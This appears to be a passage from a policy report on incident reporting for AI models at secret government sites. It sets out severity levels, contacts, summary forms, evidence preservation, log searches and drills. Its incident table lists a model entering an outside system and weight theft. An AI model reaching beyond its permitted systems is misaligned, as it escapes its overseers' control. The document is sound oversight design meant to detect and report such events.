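| Level | Examples | Operator tells the developer within | Secrecy review ends within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | People are in danger, or an attack is disrupting critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 12 hours |
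| Serious | Someone may have taken the weights, the model has entered an outside system, or a user has obtained dangerous help | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Warning | A safeguard was off, with no known harm | 24 hours | 14 days |

Suspicion should be enough to start the process. Proving a theft may take weeks of investigation, and an operator that starts on suspicion can always lower the level later.

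The developer, the operator and the government each name one person and two deputies who can receive classified details at any hour. New York will similarly require large developers to name three contacts for its regulator from 1 January 2027. The developer's contact needs a security clearance before the model arrives, because getting one can take months. That person also needs permission to share the agreed summary with colleagues without clearance. Otherwise, the only employee who knows about a theft can't ask anyone to file the report.

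The parties agree in advance on a form for an unclassified summary of an incident. It covers the date, the kind of incident, the model version, the harm so far, whether the weights may have left the site, whether outsiders are at risk, and what the site has done in response. It leaves out prompts, users' names and the purpose of the work. The summary is enough for the four items California requires and for a first EU report that marks what is missing.

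If the review period ends without an objection, the developer may send the form. To block it, the government must have a named senior official sign the refusal. The developer may still be breaking the law by not reporting, but it will have a record of who prevented the report. The location or even the existence of some sites is secret, so the government and the regulator may need to agree on code names beforehand.

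When an incident begins, the operator copies the transcripts, network logs, access records and instructions before anyone repairs the system, in a form that neither it nor the developer can alter. It also keeps the exact model version, because investigators may want to re-run it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The EU code requires developers to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, and the operator should keep its copy for as long. The one-year minimum suggested for ordinary logs in the contract would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents.

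If the developer cannot read the logs, it can give the operator a tool to search them. After a disclosure like OpenAI's in July, the developer would send every site a tool that looks for the same pattern, and the operator would report the number of matches within a week. Anthropic's two-stage method suits this well because its first stage, a simple scan, leaves only a small share of the records for closer review. An outside reviewer with security clearance should repeat some of the searches, since Anthropic's first attempt missed a case.

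Twice a year, the parties hold a joint exercise to rehearse an incident that only the organisers know about beforehand. For example, a drive holding a dummy file might be listed as missing in the operator's inventory late on the Friday before a public holiday. The organisers record when the operator noticed, when the developer heard, when the secrecy review ended and when the report was ready to send. If the review takes four days instead of two, the parties can appoint more reviewers or shorten the form. Another exercise could plant a transcript in records from six months earlier and ask the operator to find it.
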